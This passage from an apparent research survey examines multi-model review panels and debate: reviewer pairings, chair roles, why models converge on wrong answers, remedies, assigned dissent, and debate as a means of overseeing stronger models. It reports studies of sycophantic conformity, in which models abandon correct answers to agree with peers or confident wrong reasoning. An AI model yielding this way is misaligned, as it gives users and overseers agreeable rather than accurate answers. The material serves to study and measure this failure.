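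Pairs of reviewers differed more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two by Claude found 64. But on the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. The improvement over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from mixing model families, a possibility the survey also warned about.

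The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by keywords, and the error descriptions were in Korean. In the run used to compare pairs, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other models wrote mostly in Korean.

The kind of text mattered too. With the same prompt, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 29.8) but worse on tutorials (24.5 against 40.7). Reviewers from other families also made a mistake of their own, claiming that real tools or features Claude had mentioned did not exist. This accounted for 136 of their 1,995 false alarms. The blue team's right of reply helps here because the author can point to the documentation.

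*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a similar comparison in code review, in which models from two families each found faults that the other missed. But the comparison did not include a second run within each family, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. The paper also cites a larger test of 2,880 scenarios, in which different models approved 62.9 per cent of risky proposals when they read the same evidence and 22.9 per cent when the evidence came from independent sources. Giving the critic its own sources may therefore matter more than using a model from a different developer.

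### Should the chair also answer the question?

In LLM Council, the chair is also a member. This design needs no extra model, and the chair has already worked through the problem, but it may favour its own answer. A chair that isn't a member has no answer of its own to favour, but it has to rule on a problem it hasn't tried to solve.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) uses the second arrangement. Two models exchange feedback once, and a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, acts only as judge. The judged debates beat the debaters' single-model scores in 20 of 21 settings. The exchange seems to have helped, because the debaters' own answers also improved in 19 of the 21 settings. The judged scores alone would not show this, since the larger judge could have known the answers already.

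The study also reports that the judge scored 79.2 per cent when answering alone. Designers of any panel should know how its chair scores alone, because if the panel scores lower, it would be better to let the chair answer. The experiment didn't test the same model as chair both with and without answering first, so it can't settle whether a chair should answer first.

### Fixed roles or changing roles?

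Fixed roles are simple and make a system's behaviour easier to predict. Changing the roles from question to question makes sense if different models are good at different questions. The last row of the first table comes from Meta-Debate, which assigns the roles afresh for each question. Every model first attempts every role. All the models then score the attempts, including their own. Each role goes to the model with the highest average score for it, and one model can get several roles.

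In one tryout for the negative side, a model that agreed with the affirmative side's wrong answer scored 2 out of 5, while another that disagreed and gave the right answer scored 5. Compared with using Claude in every role, Meta-Debate answered 22 more questions correctly in the two-sided format and 33 more in the other format. With three models and three roles, Meta-Debate needs nine tryouts and nine rounds of scoring before the debate begins.

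Some of that gain may have little to do with roles. The scoring criteria include reaching the right answer, so the tryouts also compare three solutions, which random assignment does not do. A fairer baseline would have the three models answer, score their answers in the same way and return the best one without a debate.

The case for rotating roles on a schedule, regardless of the question, is weaker. Over many questions, rotation should score near the average of the fixed assignments it uses. The three random assignments averaged 52.8 per cent in the two-sided format, slightly below the score with Claude in every role. If a designer doesn't know which assignment is best, rotation avoids using a poor one for every question, but it also uses the best one only some of the time.

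### A worked assignment

Suppose a designer has three models from different developers. Model A answers 80 per cent of the designer's own test questions correctly, B 72 per cent and C 60 per cent. A reasonable first assignment is to make A the blue team, C the red team and B the chair.

The argument for making A the blue team is based on the finding in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* that accuracy before the debate best predicts accuracy after it. That result comes from logic puzzles and may not carry over to reports or advice.

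The case against C as the chair is mostly arithmetic. Out of 100 questions, A gets 80 right. Suppose C objects to 8 of A's 20 wrong answers and to 12 of its 80 right ones, and that each objection comes with a rival answer, which is correct whenever A is wrong. If the chair rules correctly on a share $p$ of these 20 disputes, the number of right answers at the end is

$$80 + 8p - 12(1-p) = 68 + 20p$$

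A chair that rules correctly on three-quarters of the disputes raises the total to 83, while one that is right on only half lowers it to 78. The chair has to be right on more than 60 per cent of the disputes to improve the total, and disputed questions are probably harder than average. C is right on only 60 per cent of ordinary questions, so it would probably make the panel worse than A alone. B has more margin above the 60 per cent threshold, but the designer still needs to measure how accurate either model is on disputed questions.

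That leaves C as the red team, the placement with the least support. The main advantage is that a stronger chair can reject C's bad objections. In Song's data, the weakest reviewer found the fewest planted errors, but its complaints were correct slightly more often than GPT-5.4's. Song still advises against lightweight reviewers from another family, because they did no better than the author model reviewing its own work. The designer should compare C with a second session of A, and drop C if it finds nothing that A misses.

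It is also uncertain whether A or B should be the chair. In the Mixture-of-Agents experiment, the choice of chair changed the score by almost 20 points, which favors giving A that role. But Qwen, the best chair in that experiment, was weaker than WizardLM when each answered alone. Solo scores can also be a poor guide to the other roles. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested Claude and Pixtral alone on the science questions, the two models scored less than two points apart. The gap was almost ten points when each model filled all three roles in the two-sided debate. The designer should therefore run the panel on the same questions before and after swapping A and B, and only then fix the roles.

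## Why do models agree on a wrong answer?

Models can agree on a wrong answer even when one of them began with the right one. Suppose three models attempt the rolling-circle puzzle. Two give the obvious answer, 3, and the third gives the right one, 4. After a round of discussion, all three answer 3. If the third model had no good reason to change, this is sycophantic convergence, in which models agree because they yield to one another. Mixing base models addresses mistakes that models share before they read each other's answers, but here the third model adopted the mistake during the discussion.

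### Yielding and its look-alikes

A member may also change its answer for two other reasons, which can look the same in a transcript. It may find another member's argument convincing, which is the purpose of discussion, although a convincing argument can still be wrong. Or it may change its answer just because the system asked again. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can produce a different answer, and a model may take an instruction to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

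In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these kinds of change. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions without seeing one another's answers. They disagreed on 1,048, and the experiment continued with 1,040 of those. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time. It reconsidered alone, saw which options the other four had chosen, or saw both their choices and their reasoning. Five copies and 1,040 questions make 5,200 cases.

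| What the member did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Held firm in both conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

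In 1,687 of the other cases the member never changed its answer, and 143 followed different patterns.

Members changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing their peers' choices. In 1,342 of those cases, the largest group, the same member had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, so the change did not depend on peers. An experimenter who counted only the changes after discussion would have attributed all 2,436 to peer influence.

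The second row of the table comes closest to sycophantic convergence, because these members changed their answers without hearing any argument. Even so, slightly more of them moved to the right answer than away from it. The members in the third row seem to have been persuaded, and slightly more of them moved away from the right answer than to it. Being persuaded was therefore no safer than following the others' choices.

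Following peers can be reasonable when they are equally able. Hao and colleagues measured how often members changed their answers after seeing their peers' choices, adjusting for how many peers shared each member's first answer. Among members who were wrong and had at least one correct peer, about 33 per cent switched to the right answer. About 24 per cent of the members who were right switched to a wrong one. Almost half of the members who kept a wrong answer that no peer shared had no correct peer to follow.

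Some of the changes counted as peer influence were probably still random, because each member reconsidered alone only once, and a member that kept its answer then might have changed it on another try. On 198 graduate-level science questions, repeated answers to the same prompt differed in 22.4 per cent of comparisons. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On the same questions, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8 per cent of answers, and an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7 per cent.

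### What makes a model give in?

One proposed cause is training that rewards agreeableness. Developers refine chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind people prefer. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced sycophancy partly to people's preference for agreeable-sounding responses. A model that has learned to agree with users may also agree too readily with other models.

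Removing flattering examples from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The trained model picked up sycophancy from the model that had written the preferred responses, even though an audit of the data found no overt sycophantic agreement and only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn. Six related training methods had the same effect. But the tests used pushback from a user rather than from other models, so applying the result to panels is an inference. None of the panel experiments in this section compares one model before and after such training.

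Models may also agree on a wrong answer because they defer to confident wording. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing a model one peer with a wrong answer and changing only how the peer presented that answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
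| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A bare claim of correctness made almost no difference to GPT-4o but raised Qwen3-Plus's rate by 14 points. Plausible reasoning worked best on all three models, so a well-made wrong argument seems more dangerous than a confident tone. Length alone may have given the longer messages an advantage. The rates are much higher than an ordinary discussion would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

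The third proposed cause is the pull of a shared majority view. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), give a mathematical account of it. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea, $\theta$, such as a way to read the problem, and then writes an answer that fits it. If $x$ is the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the answers from the last round, the probability that a member next writes $z'$ is

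$$P(z' \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,x) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(z' \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The product at the end is the influence of the answers that the member has read. Each answer multiplies the weight of the ideas that would explain it. Suppose a member considers the reading of the circle puzzle that leads to 4 four times as likely as the one that leads to 3. It then reads three answers of 3, each of which is twice as likely under the mistaken reading. The odds in favour of 4 become

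$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the member now favours 3 by two to one. This would be sound reasoning only if the three answers were independent evidence, which copies of one model don't provide.

Estornell and Liu prove three consequences. In a panel of identical models, the chance that another round changes the favoured idea approaches zero as the panel grows. If enough members give similar answers, those answers outweigh everything else, including the question. The panel's expected accuracy falls as more members share a misconception. The first two results describe very large panels, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in a panel of three.

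Experiments suggest that models are swayed by how many of their peers give an answer. Estornell and Liu showed models 11 earlier responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely a model was to repeat it. Hao and colleagues varied how many of a model's four peers were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6 per cent with no correct peers, 14.0 with one, 61.2 with two and 89.2 with three. The largest increase came between one and two correct peers, when the wrong peers were no longer a majority.

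A member that gives in also adds to the majority the others see in the next round. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studies how sycophancy spreads through multi-agent systems in this way.

### How often does a panel lose the right answer?

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measure these losses by assigning the panel to one of four states:

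- **Positive agreement:** every member gives the right answer.
- **Negative agreement:** every member agrees on a wrong answer.
- **Positive disagreement:** the members disagree, and at least one is right.
- **Negative disagreement:** the members disagree, and all of them are wrong.

Disagreement collapse occurs when a panel starts in positive disagreement and fails to reach positive agreement. With the states abbreviated to their initials, the disagreement collapse rate is

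$$\text{DCR} = \frac{\left|\,(NA_{\text{final}} \cup ND_{\text{final}} \cup PD_{\text{final}}) \cap PD_0\,\right|}{\left|\,PD_0\,\right|}$$

where $PD_0$ is the set of questions that began in positive disagreement. Suppose there are 100 such questions. After the discussion, the members all give the right answer on 45 and all agree on a wrong one on 26. They still disagree on the other 29, with at least one member right on 24 and none right on 5. The rate is $(26 + 5 + 24)/100 = 55$ per cent.

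Yao and colleagues tested panels of two or three members running on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or both. The panels answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and the full validation set of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Members exchanged answers for five rounds. In half the arrangements, a Qwen judge then had to choose one of their answers. The table gives the CommonsenseQA results in per cent.

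| Panel | Best member alone | Accuracy without judge | Accuracy with judge | Collapse without judge | Collapse with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.50 | 83.62 | 86.65 | 81.71 | 41.27 |
| Two Llama | 85.01 | 83.70 | 85.25 | 86.36 | 41.18 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.50 | 81.00 | 86.49 | 80.41 | 35.51 |
| Three Qwen | 85.50 | 85.59 | 86.08 | 43.36 | 50.00 |
| Three Llama | 85.01 | 84.52 | 85.42 | 49.35 | 38.89 |
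| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.50 | 85.91 | 86.65 | 43.32 | 59.09 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 85.50 | 84.93 | 86.40 | 51.57 | 50.00 |

With two Qwen members, adding a judge cut the collapse rate from 81.71 to 41.27 per cent. Part of that fall follows from the definition, because the rate counts unresolved disagreement as collapse and a judge always resolves it. In the count of 100 questions, a judge who tossed a coin on the 24 unresolved cases with a right answer available would get 12 right and lower the rate from 55 to 43 per cent. A coin toss between a right and a wrong answer picks the wrong one half the time, so 41.27 per cent is only modestly better than chance. Accuracy for the two Qwen members rose by just three points.

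In panels of three, the judge raised the collapse rate in five of the eight settings across both tests, but accuracy rose in all eight. This may be because the two collapse rates cover different questions. Yao and colleagues describe the judge's rate as how often it backs a wrong answer when a right one is available, and those may not be the same questions on which the members first disagreed. Either way, a lower collapse rate doesn't guarantee a more accurate panel.

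According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy "yields lower accuracy than single-agent baselines". That is true of five of the six two-member settings without a judge, but panels of three beat their best member alone in six of eight settings without a judge and in all eight with one. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen members without a judge scored 72.10 per cent, while one alone scored 66.46. The single model had only one attempt in these comparisons, so they don't show that discussion was the best use of the extra computation.

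To test whether sycophancy causes the collapses, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 0 to 100 how far each member echoed the others without independent reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, these ratings correlated at 0.902 with how often members abandoned right answers. For judges, the correlation between echoing and collapse was 0.639. The 0.902 correlation is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to look for members that changed their responses to match others. The members also had to keep their explanations within 100 words, which may have made independent reasoning look like echoing.

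### Does the discussion do the damage?

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared majority votes taken before and after two rounds of discussion. They formed ten trios from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each trio answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers ran the experiment five times. Discussion lowered accuracy for all ten trios on CommonsenseQA and for seven on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy for four trios and raised it for six.

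The largest drop was in a trio with one Llama and two Mistral members, whose MMLU score fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. Scores also fell when the stronger model was in the majority. A trio with two Llama members and one Mistral lost 8.2 points on MMLU, 8.0 on CommonsenseQA and 6.8 on GSM8K. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, since a trio with two GPT members and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. A trio with one member of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

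Wynn and colleagues found that members moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Members were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it, as the majority account predicts. But the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered alone, and members were prompted for "an updated answer", so peers may not have caused some of these changes. CommonsenseQA is also an awkward test of whether members lose knowledge. One sample question is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating", so a change scored as right to wrong may be a move between two defensible answers.

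Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added the missing control. Each team had ten copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Each member answered and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the answers and reasoning of its nine peers. In one control, it saw only its own previous answer. In another, it read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether extra text in the prompt is harmful regardless of its relevance. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger and more unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every column of results except the first is based on the team's vote.

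| Test and model | One model, one answer | Revised alone | Read unrelated reasoning | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

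Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard, but the score rose even more in the control, where members revised alone. Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failures to three pathways. They call the first sycophantic conformity and measure it by how often a member's answer matched the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. The rate reached 85.5 per cent for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but it measures agreement, and the share of members who gave in is much smaller. The rate probably includes many members who already held the common answer, since on average 87.2 per cent of each team agreed before the debate, and members gave up only 12.9 per cent of their right answers. When the peers' answers belonged to unrelated questions, the rate was about 25 per cent, as chance would produce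 with four options.

In the second pathway, contextual fragility, a model abandons right answers because reading other text disrupts it, rather than through sycophancy. Ministral abandoned 70.0 per cent of its right answers during debates on GSM-Hard, but its members agreed less than when they revised alone (42.3 per cent against 55.2). They lost the right answer without settling on another. Compared with revising alone, Ministral scored 17.0 points lower after reading unrelated reasoning and 27.6 points lower after debate, so well over half of the damage may come from having to read other text.

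In the third pathway, consensus collapse, at least one member still has the right answer, but the team votes for a wrong one. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral member was right on 53.0 per cent of problems after the debate, while the team was right on 20.7 per cent, a gap of 32.3 points. Debate doesn't always cause such gaps. On MMLU-Hard, all three models had larger gaps when members revised their answers alone than when they debated. Llama's gap, for example, was 41.7 points after revising alone and 24.3 after debate. Lucky guesses on four-option questions probably account for part of the MMLU-Hard gaps.

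Ministral's results on MMLU-Hard also show how easily researchers can mistake a technical fault for social pressure. With a limit of 350 tokens (pieces of words) per reply, debate scored 40.7 per cent and revising alone scored 67.0. By the last round of debate, 82.2 per cent of replies hit the limit before giving an answer in the required format. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the difference from 26.3 points to 3.3, and the table uses the results from the higher limit.

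All the main tests used small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM-Hard. Its answers matched the previous majority 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the smaller model. This suggests that size alone doesn't make members more independent, but the measure has the weakness described above, and the result is limited evidence about the strongest current models.

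### Which remedies work?

Having members commit to an answer before discussion does not stop them from giving in. Members in all of these experiments answered first, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's prompts reminded them of what they had written. Early answers are useful because a program can save and count them. In Wynn and colleagues' data, the vote on first answers was more accurate than the vote after discussion in 21 of 30 comparisons. On 100 GSM-Hard attempts, Ministral's teams failed after debate but succeeded by revising alone. In 56 of those attempts, a majority had been right at the start. But an early vote also loses any corrections that discussion would have made, such as those behind the fully mixed trio's 5.6-point gain.

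Hiding authorship is not enough either. In experiments by Yao, Wynn, Bertalanič and their colleagues, members read answers from unnamed "agents" and still abandoned their own correct answers. A member can see how many peers disagree with it even without knowing their names.

Hiding the vote count is harder, because members can count the answers they read. Bertalanič and Fortuna came close by showing each Qwen member only two of its nine peers. On MMLU-Hard, matches with the majority fell from 85.5 to 77.2 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 60.7 per cent. Estornell and Liu instead kept the five most dissimilar responses out of 11, which made models less likely to repeat the majority's answer. They also kept the responses most relevant to the question and had a model find and correct misconceptions in each response. Together, the three measures raised the MMLU score of six GPT-3.5 copies from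 74 per cent in ordinary debate to 79 per cent. Some of the measures did harm when used alone, so the gain doesn't show that hiding the majority is enough. Correcting misconceptions also requires several extra calls for each member.

Fewer rounds should limit the damage. Yao and colleagues found that members echoed one another more as the debate went on, and they recommend stopping after two or three rounds. Wynn and colleagues found that members who had kept their right answers in the first round were less able to keep them in the second. But much of the harm can come immediately. Ministral's score on GSM-Hard fell from 27.7 to 18.3 per cent after one exchange, then recovered slightly to 20.7. Qwen's score on the same test rose with every round, so a strict limit would have lowered its accuracy.

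Yao and colleagues also recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn members. They wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who puts accuracy above agreement to a "peacemaker" who tries to please the others even at the cost of accuracy. When two Qwen members answered CommonsenseQA, making both peacemakers gave the lowest accuracy of any pairing, 81.98 per cent. The best pairing reached 83.87 per cent, only a quarter of a percentage point above the same panel without personas.

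The evidence for including a peacemaker is less consistent. It helped in a panel of one Llama and two Qwen members, but a panel of one Llama and one Qwen did best when both were troublemakers. That pair scored 82.06 per cent, below the 85.50 per cent Qwen scored alone. Its score was also the highest of 81 combinations tested on the same questions, and picking the highest of so many scores makes a persona look better than it is. In a panel made up entirely of troublemakers, members may also argue without ever changing their answers.

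ConsensAgent, by Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), tries to reduce sycophancy by optimising the prompts. Bertalanič and Fortuna say it is based on the finding that sycophancy makes debates use more computation. Yao and colleagues object that it treats yielding as purely harmful, although a member who never yields can't adopt a right answer from another member.

Wynn and colleagues tried a simpler change to the prompt, promising members a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and telling them to maximise their total. The idea came from political science studies, which had found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when correct answers earn money. Members did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they switched more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt and gave members no new way to tell which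 answer was right.

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged independence, and their results support Yao and colleagues' objection. They first used the answer key to select members who were right, had held firm alone and seemed most likely to give in. Among these, the prompt cut harmful changes by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6. But a working system has no answer key. When the selection used only information available before the discussion, the prompt reduced harmful changes by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The program could predict which members would change their answers, but not whether those changes would help or harm. Hao and colleagues conclude that debate is easiest to justify where something outside the panel can check the answers. For the member that answered 4, a short calculation of the distance travelled by the circle's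 centre could have provided that check.

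## Does assigned opposition lead to real scrutiny?

A red team gives a panel that agrees too quickly a member whose job is to disagree, but a model told to object may do so even when it has found no fault. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model asked to name three specific flaws in its own output may list three points of style. If every answer attracts such objections, the blue team and the chair have reason to ignore them and may miss a serious fault, though acting on every objection may lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

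### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists studied assigned dissent in human groups long before anyone tried it with language models. They tested devil's advocacy, in which a critic challenges a plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups had performed better with either technique than with approaches that relied on experts without any conflict.

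Those comparisons set assigned dissent against no dissent, whereas the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. In her first experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), four people sat behind partitions and discussed an injury claim by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and everyone began by favouring less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the messages always supported the participant's position. In some groups the third made the case for a much higher sum, presented either as the sender's real opinion or as a devil's advocate role the experimenter had assigned. The arguments were identical in both cases.

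Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it contradicted the role, or knew that it matched the role. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same script during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, and the participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the script, the role did not have this effect. The Spirituality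 & Health article suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Genuine disagreement among members did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

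These findings are consistent with Schwenk's, since a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than a real opponent. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and proposals, not whether a group reached the right answer. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees the others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

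In a panel of models, the closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is a member that reached a different answer before the discussion. A designer could give that member the red-team role, although none of these experiments involved models. The system can also hide the assignment so that the blue team has no reason to discount an objection as role-playing.

### What a hostile instruction changes

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tests hidden assignments as part of a larger experiment. Panels of two or three members discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Before each reply, a member received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to look for weaknesses, or no instruction about tone. A member given the hostile instruction could still agree if it was convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. With each reply, the member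 reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose.

Members reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the panel, and in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile ones. Whether they shifted to qualified agreement or qualified disagreement depended on the base models. When two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra debated under hostile instructions, 71.3 per cent of replies gave qualified agreement and only 12.0 per cent gave qualified disagreement. In mixed pairs, qualified disagreement rose to 43.7 per cent. Members reported outright disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies across the whole experiment. The reports broadly matched what the members wrote, since a model from another family rated the replies without seeing the reports and gave the same rating in at least four-fifths of cases.

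Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons, but some criticism improved the reasons behind an answer. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling kept its answer but withdrew the claim about rights.

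In the test of hidden assignments, the system told one member of a mixed pair to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member, the recipient, didn't know about this instruction. The table compares 300 such cases with the same debates without the instruction.

| Percentage of cases | Ordinary debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agreed with the message | 52.3 | 0.0 |
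| Recipient strongly agreed with the challenger | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| Recipient leaned towards disagreeing with the challenger | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Recipient changed its survey option | 6.4 | 7.7 |

Forced opposition made both members argue more, but it led to only about four more changes of option in 300 cases. Hiding the assignment was therefore not enough to make opposition persuasive.

These results can't show whether the members were right to keep their answers, because a survey question about university education has no correct answer to check against. An answer counts as "unchanged" whether the member had good reasons for it or the critic failed to change a poorly reasoned one. On questions with known answers, researchers can separate the wrong answers that members kept from the right ones.

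Some evidence suggests that members stick to an answer partly because they have already given it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9 per cent when it had read only the question, and 93.0 per cent once its own answer was part of the discussion. Objections did weaken its support for its reasons. When asked to rate its earlier written position from 1 to 7, Qwen averaged 6.76 after reading neutral filler text and 5.54 after reading a forced objection. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

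### Opposition for the judge's benefit

A red team is useful if the judge decides better after hearing both sides, even if the blue team never changes its mind. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate between AI models in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes one of their early tests, in which two models argued over whether an image showed a 5 or a 6 by revealing pixels to a weaker judge. The judge was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when it saw randomly chosen pixels.

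Six years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with language models. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

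| Help the judge received | Model judges (% correct) | Human judges (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Two debaters | 76 | 88 |

Much of the benefit arises because the judge cannot read the story. If one debater quotes a misleading sentence, the other can quote the next one, which the judge would not otherwise see. Opposition therefore gives the judge new evidence as well as criticism. Model judges that could read the whole story did better still, at 92.5 per cent.

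Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Quanta Magazine's statement that debate "always led to more accuracy" is true only of the comparison with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser is so often told to defend a wrong answer. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all.

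One of their formats resembles a red-team exchange. A model, acting as the blue team, chose the answer it would have given anyway, and an opponent had to argue for the other one. Compared with hearing only the blue team, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the blue team is wrong.

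Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic can help a judge who already has all the evidence. A strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A critic running on the same model decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker judge then marked it right or wrong. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's F1 score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the solver defend its answer. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

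In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique, summarising it instead. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds.

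Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models, again without hidden evidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had to argue consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up defending the same position in different words.

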